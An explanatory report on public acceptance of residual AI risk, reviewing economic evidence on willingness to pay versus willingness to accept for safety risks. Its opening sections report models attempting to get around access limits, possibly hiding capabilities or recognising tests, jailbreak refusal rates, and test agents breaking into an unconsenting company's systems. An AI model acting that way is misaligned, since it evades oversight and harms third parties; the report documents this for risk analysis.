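# Public acceptance of remaining AI risk in exchange for benefits or compensation

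## What is the public being asked to accept?

Public acceptance of AI risk means that people, including those who neither build nor use AI systems, are willing to live with the harm these systems might cause. The companies that build the most capable systems test each one, add safeguards, judge how much danger is left and decide whether to release it. They do not claim to have removed every danger. The risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and part of it falls on people who had no say in the decision to release the system.

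Every technology carries some residual risk. Cars have brakes and airbags, but people still die on the roads. The worst outcomes discussed for AI are far larger than a car crash, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate how likely they are.

### The risk that developers leave in place

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with each new model to report the tests it ran before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February uses "catastrophic" to cover harms as severe as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so even a low risk may be serious.

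In February Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and in August it raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains that the company raised the estimate because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer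 registered gains in capability.

Residual risk has a known part and a part that testers may have missed. For Opus 5.5, the known part includes the model's attempts to get around limits on what it may access. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), such attempts were about 85% less frequent than with two earlier models, and Anthropic described all of them as low in severity. The company also acknowledged that current evaluations cannot find every potential failure before release.

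OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model at this level can, with suitable tools, find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. Two days before the release, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. When its testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5%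 shows that the model's refusals sometimes fail, but it is not an estimate of successful attacks, because further filters and account checks are also in place.

A developer can usually reduce residual risk further, but doing so can make a model less convenient to use. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic set what it called a temporarily wider safety margin against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) while it worked to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. In this sense, the developer decides how much risk remains at release by weighing convenience against safety.

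The remaining risk also looks larger or smaller depending on what an assessor compares it with. Anthropic's February report distinguishes "marginal" risk, which the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the company's safety policy, notes that Anthropic has committed to publishing both assessments and its reasons for continuing. The absolute figure is closer to what matters for a member of the public, because if ten companies each add a little risk, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but a bystander is exposed to the combined risk.

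### Benefits, compensation and safety in exchange

The public might get one of three things in return for accepting the remaining risk. These offers have similar names, but a person may accept one and reject another.

The most familiar thing offered in return for accepting risk is a benefit of the technology itself. Anthropic (2026) says on its safety policy web page that it expects AI to speed up scientific discovery and transform healthcare and education. A new cure or a cheaper service would be such a benefit. Opus 5.5, for example, went on sale at $4 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), down from $5 for the previous model. These benefits do not necessarily reach the people who bear the risk. Someone who never uses the model gains from a lower price only if a business passes on the saving.

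Compensation is something extra that a person receives for bearing the risk, such as cash, a regular dividend from AI profits, or insurance. The standard example in economics is the higher wage that employers pay for dangerous jobs. Unlike cash, insurance pays only after harm occurs, so it is less useful against a disaster that kills the policyholder or bankrupts the insurer. The same payment can be a benefit or compensation, depending on its terms. If a government shares AI profits because the country has grown richer, the money is a benefit, but it is compensation if the government pays it on condition that people put up with a risk.

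The remaining offer is a reduction in some other risk. Hammitt gives two everyday examples in *Valuing Health Risks*. Cycling improves heart health but raises the chance of injury in a crash, and both effects fall on the cyclist. A pregnant woman who eats fish containing mercury and dioxins lowers her risk of heart disease, but she raises her risk of cancer and exposes her child to a risk of developmental harm. In this case the gain and part of the loss fall on different people, so weighing one against the other requires a judgement about fairness.

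AI developers make offers of this kind too. OpenAI presents Astra's skill at finding security flaws partly as help for defenders, who could repair the flaws before an attacker uses them. Anthropic made a broader version of the argument in February, when it wrote that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as making risk-reducing practices workable and informing the world about AI. Much of the argument is that tolerating the risk from one careful developer lowers the risk from the industry as a whole. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on what the other developers would have done otherwise.

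A cost-benefit test also leaves open who gains and who loses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risks, states the aim that the benefits of the company's models should exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Under what economists call the Hicks-Kaldor criterion, a policy raises welfare when its total benefits outweigh its total costs, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The criterion doesn't require them to pay, so a decision can pass the test and still leave some people worse off, with the question of their compensation unresolved.

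### Chosen and imposed risks

A company that gives an AI agent access to its files risks its own property. It can weigh the warnings against the convenience, and it can stop. Patients have made no such choice when an attacker uses AI to break into their hospital's computers. OpenAI's account of Astra describes a similar case. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers and had not agreed to be a target.

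The most serious AI risks are mostly imposed, and refusing to use the products gives little protection from them. Anthropic claims in its August report that, for several forms of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. The unreleased model that Axios described is an extreme case. Anthropic's staff used it heavily and the company had no plans to sell it, so the public bore whatever risk it posed without being able to buy the service.

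Whether people chose a risk affects how far older evidence applies. A construction worker who takes a higher wage for dangerous work has accepted the risk and the payment together, and can leave if a better job turns up. The wage is good evidence of what that worker accepted, but much weaker evidence of what a neighbour would want for a similar danger that somebody else had decided on. Hammitt lists voluntariness and control among the features that influence people's valuations, and asks whether people give them too much weight. Most people see a difference between chosen and imposed risks of equal size, and they are not obviously wrong, although an analyst who counts only deaths would see none.

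### How economists put a price on risk

Economists use two basic measures of what a change in risk is worth to a person. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most someone would give up to have a risk reduced. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least someone would take as compensation for bearing an added risk. Researchers infer these amounts from people's actual choices, such as which job they take ("revealed preference"), or ask for them in surveys ("stated preference").

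Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death this year, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million. On average, removing the risk prevents one death in the group, and nobody can know in advance whose. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per death expected. Here it is $10 million, which one can also get from a single person's answer:

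VSL = WTP ÷ change in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The example is realistic in scale, since Hammitt uses a value of a statistical life of $9.3 million in his calculations. Governments rely on such figures. According to the survey article *Valuation of Health Risks*, US federal agencies must weigh costs against benefits for any proposal with an economic impact above $100 million. Some agencies also publish recommended values for the risk of death.

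The name misleads many people. A VSL of $10 million describes how people trade money against small risks, and applying it to large ones is unsafe. It does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million, or that a court should value a victim at that sum. It also does not reflect whether deaths happen separately or all at once. If the same 100,000 people faced a 1-in-100,000 chance that all of them would die together, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be unchanged, and the calculation would again give $10 million. Many people would regard that as a very different danger, and it more closely resembles an AI catastrophe.

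Now put the reverse question to the same people. Nobody is offering to remove a risk; someone wants to add one of 1 in 100,000, and each person names the smallest payment that would make it acceptable. Standard theory predicts an answer close to $100. The theory treats a person as weighing two possible states, alive and dead. Let *p* be the chance of survival, *w* the person's wealth, *A(w)* the value of that wealth to someone who lives and *D(w)* its value to someone who dies, for instance as a bequest. The person's expected wellbeing is

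*p* × *A(w)* + (1 − *p*) × *D(w)*

WTP is the payment that brings this total back to its starting level after *p* has risen. WTA is the receipt that brings it back after *p* has fallen. For a very small change in *p*, both come to the size of the change multiplied by the same rate:

VSL = [*A(w)* − *D(w)*] ÷ [*p* × *A′(w)* + (1 − *p*) × *D′(w)*]

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator is the average value of one more dollar, where *A′* and *D′* are its value in each state. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, who also has more to lose, so the VSL rises with wealth. A policy-maker who adds up willingness to pay across a population therefore gives more weight to the preferences of the rich.

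People tend to ask for more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it, often several times more, and some will not name a price at all. A proposal that adds an AI risk may therefore look worthwhile if an analyst values the risk at what people would pay to avoid it, but not if the analyst uses what they would demand to accept it.

Some people hold sacred values, which they say nobody may trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. If someone holds safety as a sacred value and a small payment doesn't persuade them, a larger one may offend them.

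There is less direct evidence on how people value AI risk than on how they value the risks of chemicals, roads, nuclear waste and self-driving cars. Most evidence on AI risk has to come from surveys, because job markets and house prices don't show what a bystander would want in return for accepting a small chance of an AI catastrophe. Surveys about small risks are difficult even for familiar hazards. Many people, Hammitt notes, have to stop and work out whether 5 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 is the larger chance. In theory, people should be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in a small risk. But when Hammitt and a colleague surveyed some 2,900 Americans about illness from contaminated food, the responses implied that doubling the reduction would raise willingness to pay by only about 40%. In a similar survey on chronic illness, willingness to pay did rise in proportion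 to the reduction.

Those respondents had a stated probability, but Anthropic's published rating for misalignment risk is just "low". Anyone deciding what payment would make that risk acceptable would first have to guess whether "low" meant one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

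## How much more do people ask to accept a risk than they pay to remove it?

To measure the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP), researchers have to give people a specific probability, since nobody can price a risk described only as "low". The economist Richard Thaler did this in 1980 with two classroom questions about a disease that kills quickly and painlessly. In the first, you have a 1-in-1,000 chance of having already caught the disease, and you name the most you would pay for a cure. In the second, researchers need volunteers to run the same risk with no cure available, and you name the least you would accept to take part.

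Thaler gave a typical pair of answers in which a person would pay $200 to remove a chance of dying but ask $10,000 to accept the same chance. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $200,000, and the second implies $10 million. He offered the pair as an illustration, so the ratio of 50 is not an estimate for a whole population.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 2,058 Americans in early 2025. It was one of 16 classic experiments in a dataset built for simulating individual people with language models. Each person saw one of three versions of the problem and answered the same version again about two weeks later. In both rounds, people demanded more on average to take on the risk than they would pay to eliminate it, and they would pay even less to reduce it only partly.

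The direction of Thaler's gap holds up in a large, recent sample, but its size is harder to compare because the question has changed. The new wording, under the heading *Block* in the project's documentation, describes a trial of a vaccine that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving the volunteer a fatal disease. Respondents choose the lowest acceptable payment from a list that starts at $10 and rises to at least $250,000, which limits how much they can demand. Both versions of the question concern a risk that the person is free to decline.

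### Insecticide and toilet bowl cleaner

While Thaler's disease was imaginary, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, asked about injuries from products that people already kept at home. Interviewers from a marketing firm recruited just over 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. All had used the type of product they were asked about within the past year.

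Each shopper examined an invented brand with a professionally printed label, either an insecticide at $10 a bottle or a toilet bowl cleaner at $2. The interviewer said that misusing the product caused two kinds of injury, each occurring 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. For the insecticide, these were poisoning by inhalation and skin poisoning. For the cleaner, they were lung damage from the gas that forms when it mixes with bleach, and eye burns. In households with a child under five, child poisoning replaced skin poisoning and eye burns as the second injury.

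In five of the six questions, shoppers said how much more per bottle they would pay for a safer version of the product. The safer versions eliminated one risk, the other, or both, or cut both by 5 or by 10 injuries per 10,000 bottles. In the last question, both risks rose from 15 to 16 per 10,000, and shoppers named the discount that would make up for the increase. If someone would not take the riskier bottle even for free, the interviewer asked how much they would need to be paid to use it.

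| Product and household | Average extra payment for 5 fewer injuries of each kind | Average discount for 1 more injury of each kind | Share who found the riskier product too risky to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $2.86 | 77.2% |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $3.19 | 68.1% |
| Cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $5.52 | 61.5% |
| Cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $1.28 | 74.3% |

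(Injuries are per 10,000 bottles. The average discounts cover only the shoppers who named one.)

Roughly seven in ten people would not accept the added risk for any sum, though it was only about 7% of the risk they already lived with. The final survey asked about an increase of only 1 injury of each kind because almost everyone in a pretest had refused an increase of 5.

The gap was still wide among the minority who named an amount. Parents of young children would pay about 37 cents per bottle for each pair of insecticide injuries avoided (one of each kind per 10,000 bottles) and wanted $3.19 to accept one more pair, almost nine times as much. For the cleaner, the ratio among parents was about 6. The same calculation gives ratios of about 14 and 42 for the two groups without young children.

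These shoppers lost nothing by refusing, since they could keep buying the old product at the old level of risk. That probably led more of them to refuse, and it limits what we can infer about AI from the survey, because members of the public who reject the terms for AI can't keep the old level of risk. Viscusi and colleagues also warn that they designed the study to test hypotheses about behaviour, not to estimate how much a population values each risk. On the other hand, the injuries were familiar and mostly survivable, and the increase in risk was tiny, so it isn't obvious why people would be more relaxed about a new risk of catastrophe.

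When asked about safer products, shoppers would pay far more for the last step down to zero risk than for an equal step higher up. Households without young children would pay 34 cents to reduce the two insecticide risks from 10 to 5 per 10,000, but $2.41 to reduce them from 5 to zero. Across the four groups, the final step was worth between 4 and 11 times as much as the step before it. Viscusi and colleagues call this a certainty premium, and Toubia and colleagues found the same preference for complete removal in 2025. No AI developer is offering complete removal. If an analyst used a value from surveys about eliminating a hazard to estimate what people would pay for a safeguard that makes an AI system somewhat less dangerous, the estimate would probably be too high.

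### Paying almost the same for different risks

The ratios of 6 to 42 compare what shoppers asked to accept one extra injury with a fifth of what they would pay to avoid five injuries of each kind. Dividing by five may mislead because it assumes that people pay in proportion to the risk they avoid, and these shoppers did not. When the reduction doubled from 5 injuries to 10, the average payment rose by only 24 to 32%.

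If a shopper would pay as much to avoid one injury as to avoid five, the $3.19 parents asked to accept the riskier insecticide should be compared with the full $1.84 they would pay to avoid five injuries. Their ratio then falls from almost nine to less than two. On this extreme assumption, the four groups' ratios range from about 1.3 to 8.5. The researchers never asked about a cut of one injury, so the true ratios presumably lie between these figures and the larger ones. People in all four groups still demanded more than they would pay, even leaving out everyone who refused.

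Economists call valuations scope insensitive when they change little, or not at all, with the size of the thing being valued. Viscusi and colleagues saw the weakening response as support for standard theory, because someone who has bought some safety is a little poorer and has a little less to gain from buying more. This interpretation seems generous, because a dollar or two per bottle is too little to make anyone noticeably poorer.

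For very small probabilities the consequences are severe. The weak response in Hammitt's survey on contaminated food amounts roughly to a square-root rule:

WTP ∝ (change in risk)^0.5

so that

VSL ∝ 1 ÷ (change in risk)^0.5

If the same rule held for a risk of death, someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying would pay about $32 to remove a 1-in-1-million chance. The value of a statistical life (VSL) would rise from $10 million to $32 million. For a 1-in-10-million chance, they would pay $10, and the VSL would be $100 million. If the payment did not respond to the probability at all, they would still pay $100 to remove that last risk, and the VSL would be $1 billion. An analyst could get almost any value per death by choosing which probability to ask about.

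People's answers can be just as unresponsive to how bad the harm is. In Hammitt's survey on chronic illness, estimated willingness to pay for a given cut in the risk of a mild illness was $79 a year if the illness lasted one month and $165 if it lasted 40 years. Payment roughly doubled for an illness that lasted 480 times as long. Payments in the same survey did keep pace with the probability, so people who respond well to changes in probability may still respond too little to changes in severity.

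Both problems would affect a survey that asked people to price a small chance of an AI catastrophe, because the probability is tiny and the harm is larger than any they have priced before. If demands for compensation are as insensitive to scope as payments are, someone who wants $10,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk might want nearly as much for 1 in a million. The total compensation demanded by a whole population would then be a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. Comparing WTA with WTP for the same change in risk partly avoids this problem because the analyst doesn't have to divide either figure by the probability, but the ratio may still vary with the size of the risk.

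### Why the averages range from 1.7 to 7

Economists have found the gap for many kinds of goods. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999, published in a journal in 2002), Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of things such as chocolates, coffee mugs, hunting permits, nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with pathogens. They divided the average WTA by the average WTP in each of 201 experiments. The mean of these ratios was 7.17, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of "about seven".

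However, a few extreme results pull the mean up. Half of the experiments had a ratio of about 2.6 or less, while the highest ratio was 113. Horowitz and McConnell had already excluded a ratio of 2,858 from the first round of an experiment on salmonella.

Tunçel and Hammitt published a larger meta-analysis in 2014, covering 337 experiments from 76 studies, and found an overall ratio of 3.3. Much of the difference from 7.17 probably comes from their use of a geometric mean, which gives very large ratios less weight than an ordinary mean does. For three experiments with ratios of 1, 4 and 16, the ordinary mean is 7, while the geometric mean is 4, the cube root of their product.

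The two reviews group their goods somewhat differently, but both put them in much the same order:

| Type of good | Horowitz and McConnell, mean ratio | Tunçel and Hammitt, geometric mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental goods | (within public goods) | 6.2 |
| Other public or non-market goods | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 1.6 |
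| All goods | 7.2 | 3.3 |

The gap is larger for goods that are less like those sold in shops. By that pattern, an imposed AI risk belongs near the top of the table. Surveys about siting hazardous facilities are an exception in Horowitz and McConnell's data. They look like the closest match to an imposed technological risk, but their mean ratio was only 4.1. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that residents may have felt they already controlled what happened to the site, as the owner of a private good does. But the exception rests on four experiments, and people have little sense of control over an AI company's release decisions.

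The large ratios don't seem to result from careless answers, bad surveys or the use of students as participants. Horowitz and McConnell found that experiments with real money did not give significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones. Ratios were higher in designs that gave participants an incentive to state their true value, and students had lower ratios than the general public.

If anything, their figure for safety is too low, because an average can't include someone who refuses every amount. They left out a large British safety survey in which 81% of respondents said they would never accept the trade. They did include the insecticide study, but its average covers only the minority who named a sum.

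The lowest of the well-known averages comes from health care. Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*, found 13 papers with ratios from 0.60 to 4.01 and a mean of 1.73. In the individual answers from six of those papers, the ratio was 1.86, or 1.70 after adjustment for age, sex and income.

This doesn't conflict with the figure of 5.1 for health and safety, because the two reviews cover different things. Most of the people in Rotteveel and colleagues' review valued a service, such as a visit to the family doctor, an hour of care at home or methadone treatment. Losing an appointment is much less serious than accepting an added chance of death. The lowest ratio, 0.60, came from a group of only 14 methadone patients in Malaysia. The highest, 4.01, came from British parents asked about cochlear implants for their deaf children, where the stakes were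 much larger. Rotteveel and colleagues' search also missed an older study of a non-fatal injury, which had a ratio of 6.4.

Their review also shows that the ratio can depend heavily on whether people who answer "zero" are included. In an American study of methadone treatment, more than half of the patients gave a zero for at least one of the two amounts. The ratio was 3.13 with these patients and 1.30 without them. Some people answer zero because the service is worth nothing to them, and others do so to protest against having to pay at all. Rotteveel and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart.

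The health and safety average of 5.1 is the most relevant of these to an added AI risk, though it comes from only 41 experiments in 11 studies, and none of the work described here concerned a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a small risk of death. At a ratio of 5.1, each would want about $510 to take on that risk, which raises the total from $10 million to $51 million. A project with $30 million in benefits would pass a cost-benefit test if the risk were valued at $10 million, but not at $51 million.

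### Workers who change jobs

The gap seems to disappear in the American labour market. In 2014 Thomas Kniesner, James Ziliak and Kip Viscusi, who also led the insecticide study, published an analysis of how workers' pay changes when they move to a more or less dangerous job. They followed the same people over several years in a national household survey and matched each job to the fatal accident rate in its industry and occupation.

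This method compares the same worker at different times, which removes lasting differences between people, such as skill or tolerance for danger, that would distort a simple comparison of safe and dangerous jobs. A worker who moves to a riskier job and earns more has accepted money for risk, and one who takes a pay cut for a safer job has paid for safety. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak estimated the trade-off between pay and risk separately for each kind of move and found no statistically significant difference. Their baseline estimates of the value of a statistical life were around $8 million in 2001 dollars.

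These decisions involve real money, so they deserve a good deal of weight. The finding is reassuring for anyone who wants to use wage data to value safety improvements, but it is a poorer guide to imposed risks because of who appears in the data.

Suppose the going rate for a slightly more dangerous job is an extra $500 a year. A worker who would do it for $400 takes the job, while one who would want $3,000 stays where he is. The analysis records the first worker's $500 raise but not the $3,000 the second would have demanded. The raise is therefore an upper limit on the least that people who moved would have accepted. Similarly, the pay cut people take to move to a safer job is a lower limit on the most they would have paid. If employers pay one going rate for risk, both kinds of move will show the same price, even if most workers would want several times as much to accept more danger in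 their current job, or would refuse.

Workers also have practice at this kind of trade, and some economists expect the gap to shrink with experience. Horowitz and McConnell found mixed evidence for this. In five experiments with about 60 people in total, the gap for mugs and contaminated sandwiches narrowed significantly between the first and middle rounds. Other researchers repeated their trials and did not see the gap narrow, and where the ratio did drop, it often remained high. Horowitz and McConnell add that even if practice did close the gap, it would be of limited help in public policy, where people rarely get to practice.

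Releasing a powerful AI system exposes both kinds of worker in the example, the one who would have taken $400 and the one who wanted $3,000, and neither can avoid the risk by staying in the old job. An estimate of what it would take to compensate the whole public therefore has to include the people who ask for the most, whom labour-market estimates leave out.

Who holds the right to decide also affects which measure applies. Horowitz and McConnell point out that the two questions differ in how they assign property rights. If the public has a right to be free of an added AI risk, a developer has to meet the public's demand for compensation. If the developer has a right to release the system, the public can only offer to pay for more safety, and it would offer much less than it would demand in compensation. In standard theory, who holds the right makes little difference to how people value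 a small risk. But if people ask five times as much to accept a risk as they would pay to remove it, who holds the right could determine whether the system is released.

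## Why is there a gap, and is it a mistake?

Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations for the gap, and only some of them make it a mistake. A regulator can reasonably correct for the error if people ask for five times as much because they misread the question, but if the added risk really would make them that much worse off, correcting the figure means underpaying them.

### What a consistent person would ask for

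Standard theory shows how large the gap would be for somebody who makes no errors at all. Imagine a woman who faces a one-off risk of death, *r*, and who can trade it against her consumption (everything she buys and uses) for the rest of her life. Let *u(c)* be her wellbeing at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Her WTA is the rise in consumption at which

(1 − *r*) × *u*(after the rise) = *u*(before)

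Her WTP to remove the same risk is the cut in consumption at which

*u*(after paying) = (1 − *r*) × *u*(before)

Getting numbers out of these conditions requires a specific function. A convenient one is

*u(c)* = 7 − *c₀*/*c*

where *c₀* is her present consumption. Her wellbeing is now 6. It rises as she gets richer, but by less and less, and it never reaches 7. The function also gives a believable price for small risks. If she spends $40,000 a year and has 40 years to live, it implies a value of a statistical life of $9.6 million, close to the $9.3 million that Hammitt uses.

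Putting the function into the two conditions gives both amounts as shares of her present consumption:

WTA = 6*r* ÷ (1 − 7*r*)

WTP = 6*r* ÷ (1 + 6*r*)

| Risk of death | Rise in consumption she would need (WTA) | Cut she would accept to remove it (WTP) | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.006% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 6.5% | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 46% | 23% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 200% | 37.5% | 5.3 |
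| 1 in 7 | no sum is enough | 46% | no limit |

For small risks, the theory predicts almost no gap. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the two amounts should differ by about a hundredth of 1%. The theory therefore can't explain why shoppers wanted several times as much to accept one more injury per 10,000 bottles of insecticide.

The gap is wide for large risks. At 10%, this woman asks for more than five times what she would pay, and from 1 in 7 upwards she refuses every offer. At a 1-in-7 risk, even limitless wealth would give her only a 6-in-7 chance of a wellbeing just below 7, which is worth slightly less than the 6 she already has. She has no sacred value and would trade money against small risks, so refusing a large risk at any price can be rational.

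The cut-off of 1 in 7 depends on how much extra money can improve her wellbeing. If her wellbeing were instead 6 + ln(*c*/*c₀*), which has no ceiling, she would value tiny risks exactly as before but would accept a 1-in-7 risk of death for a 172% rise in her consumption. Someone who turns down a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe whatever the benefits may doubt that any amount of wealth could be worth the risk. Someone who turns down a one-in-a-million chance must have another reason.

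### When nothing can replace what is lost

Economists first tried to explain the gap with standard theory. A person can't pay more than she has, but she can ask for any amount. Receiving compensation also makes her richer, and richer people put a higher price on safety. These income effects could raise WTA above WTP, but only if the sums are large compared with her income.

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, added that the gap depends on whether the good has substitutes. If a shop sells an identical mug for $6, nobody would need much more than that to give up theirs or pay much more to get one. The owner of a unique good, such as a particular landscape, can't use the money to buy a replacement, so she may ask a very high price for it.

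Experiments partly support him. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the two amounts converged for candy bars and coffee mugs. For a reduction in health risk, which has no close substitute, the gap persisted even after people had taken part in the market repeatedly. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) found that offering a substitute narrowed the gap, but a significant difference remained.

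An imposed AI risk fits Hanemann's description well, because nobody can buy an exemption from it. But the model above already treats life as irreplaceable, and it still predicts no visible gap when the risk is tiny. So a lack of substitutes can't explain a fivefold gap at a risk of 1 in 100,000, though it may help explain why people demand so much to accept a large risk.

### Losses that count for more than gains

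The usual explanation in economics comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler argued around 1990 that people judge a change from a reference point, normally what they have now, and that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. This is called loss aversion. If λ (lambda) is the extra weight on losses and *G* is the value of a good in dollars, then in the simplest version

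WTA = λ × *G*

WTP = *G* ÷ λ

so that

WTA/WTP = λ²

Loss aversion affects both the selling price and the buying price, because the seller loses the good and the buyer loses money. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), someone who values a mug at $5 would sell it for $10 but pay only $2.50 for it, a ratio of 4. The average ratio for health and safety is 5.1, which would require a λ of about 2.3.

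A question about risk mixes two kinds of loss, money and safety. When people pay for safety, their costs go up and their risk goes down, and the reverse happens when they accept compensation. Comparing the answers therefore can't show which loss people were reacting to. To separate the two, Viscusi and Huber (2011), in *Reference-Dependent Valuations of Risk*, surveyed 4,745 American adults about drinking water and included the combinations that other researchers usually leave out, in which cost and risk rise together or fall together.

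The harm was a stomach illness lasting about a week, which 50 in every 1,000 people caught from tap water each year. Each respondent faced only one of four kinds of choice. In one, a new treatment would cut the risk to 30 per 1,000 and add $100 to the yearly water bill. Depending on the answer, Viscusi and Huber then made one option more or less attractive until the respondent was indifferent or switched. They dropped the roughly 10% of people who insisted on an option that was worse in one respect and better in none.

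| Water bill | Risk of illness | Choice | Average value of a 1-in-1,000 change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Pay more for safer water, or change nothing (WTP) | $12.50 |
| Up | Up | Pay more to keep the present risk, or let it rise | $12.52 |
| Down | Down | Have safer water, or a lower bill | $22.80 |
| Down | Up | Have a lower bill and riskier water, or change nothing (WTA) | $57.10 |

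Willingness to accept was 4.6 times willingness to pay. Income effects explained almost none of this gap. The largest change in the bill was $120, about 0.2% of average household income, and taking that sum from respondents beforehand would have changed their valuations by less than a penny. Substitutes were also available, since anyone worried about the water could buy a filter or bottled water.

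The size of the gap is less certain. More than a fifth of respondents reached the end of the series of choices without revealing a price, so Viscusi and Huber estimated their values statistically. When they instead used the last price each of these people was offered, WTA was only about twice WTP.

Viscusi and Huber conclude that the gap comes largely from how people treat costs. When the bill was rising, people valued safety the same whether the risk was rising or falling. When the bill was falling, they valued safety more in both cases, as if they cared less about a dollar saved than about a dollar spent. This contradicts the simplest models of loss aversion, in which a rising risk should increase the value of safety by the same factor whether the bill rises or falls. The factor was 1.0 when bills rose and 2.5 when they fell.

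That interaction also makes "largely" hard to quantify, because the effect of each change depends on which is made first. Starting from the WTP question, reversing the direction of the risk has no effect, and then switching from paying to receiving money accounts for the whole factor of 4.6. In the other order, switching to receiving money multiplies the value by 1.8, and reversing the risk multiplies it by 2.5. The data show that people don't treat money received and money spent as equivalent, but not that the added risk hardly mattered.

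If this carries over to AI, a yearly dividend may do less to offset a risk than its size suggests, because people may give less weight to money they receive than to the same sum they pay. But a temporary stomach illness is very different from a catastrophe, and water customers already know what such an illness is like.

### Do loss-averse people show a larger gap?

If loss aversion causes the gap, people who are more loss averse should have larger gaps. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four representative surveys of 4,000 American adults, with real money at stake. Each participant gave both a buying and a selling price for lottery tickets and faced gambles that revealed how much they disliked losses. The researchers chose lottery tickets so that both measures would be in money, since people might be loss averse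 about mugs differently than about money.

As usual, selling prices were higher than buying prices, but the gap was almost unrelated to loss aversion. This held for three measures of loss aversion and after correcting for measurement error. A related paper, *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, by Chapman and colleagues (2025), raises doubts about how common loss aversion is. More than half of its respondents accepted a simple gamble that would lose them money on average, which experts had not predicted.

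The question is still open. Chapman and colleagues report that earlier research found the link in a highly selected group of students, and they saw hints of it among their own participants with the highest scores on an intelligence test. Some studies in Germany have found the link and others have not.

Chapman and colleagues also found that buying and selling prices were unrelated within the same person, or even slightly negatively related, although one would expect somebody who values a ticket highly to name a high price in both roles. The answers weren't random, since each price was closely related to other measures of how the person handles risk. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports a weak positive correlation in student experiments, around 0.15 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

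Multiplying a WTP of $100 by the average ratio of 5.1 may give a fair guess at what a population would demand on average, but it can't identify the people who would demand the most. If safety resembles lottery tickets in this respect, someone who would pay only $20 for a safer AI system might want $5,000 to accept a riskier one. A government that wants to know who would object has to ask people directly how much they would demand to accept the risk.

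### Did people misunderstand the question?

Most people have sold something by asking for more than they expected to get. If participants treat an experiment as a negotiation, sellers will overstate the lowest price they would accept and buyers will understate the highest price they would pay. A gap will then appear even if nobody values the good differently as a seller than as a buyer.

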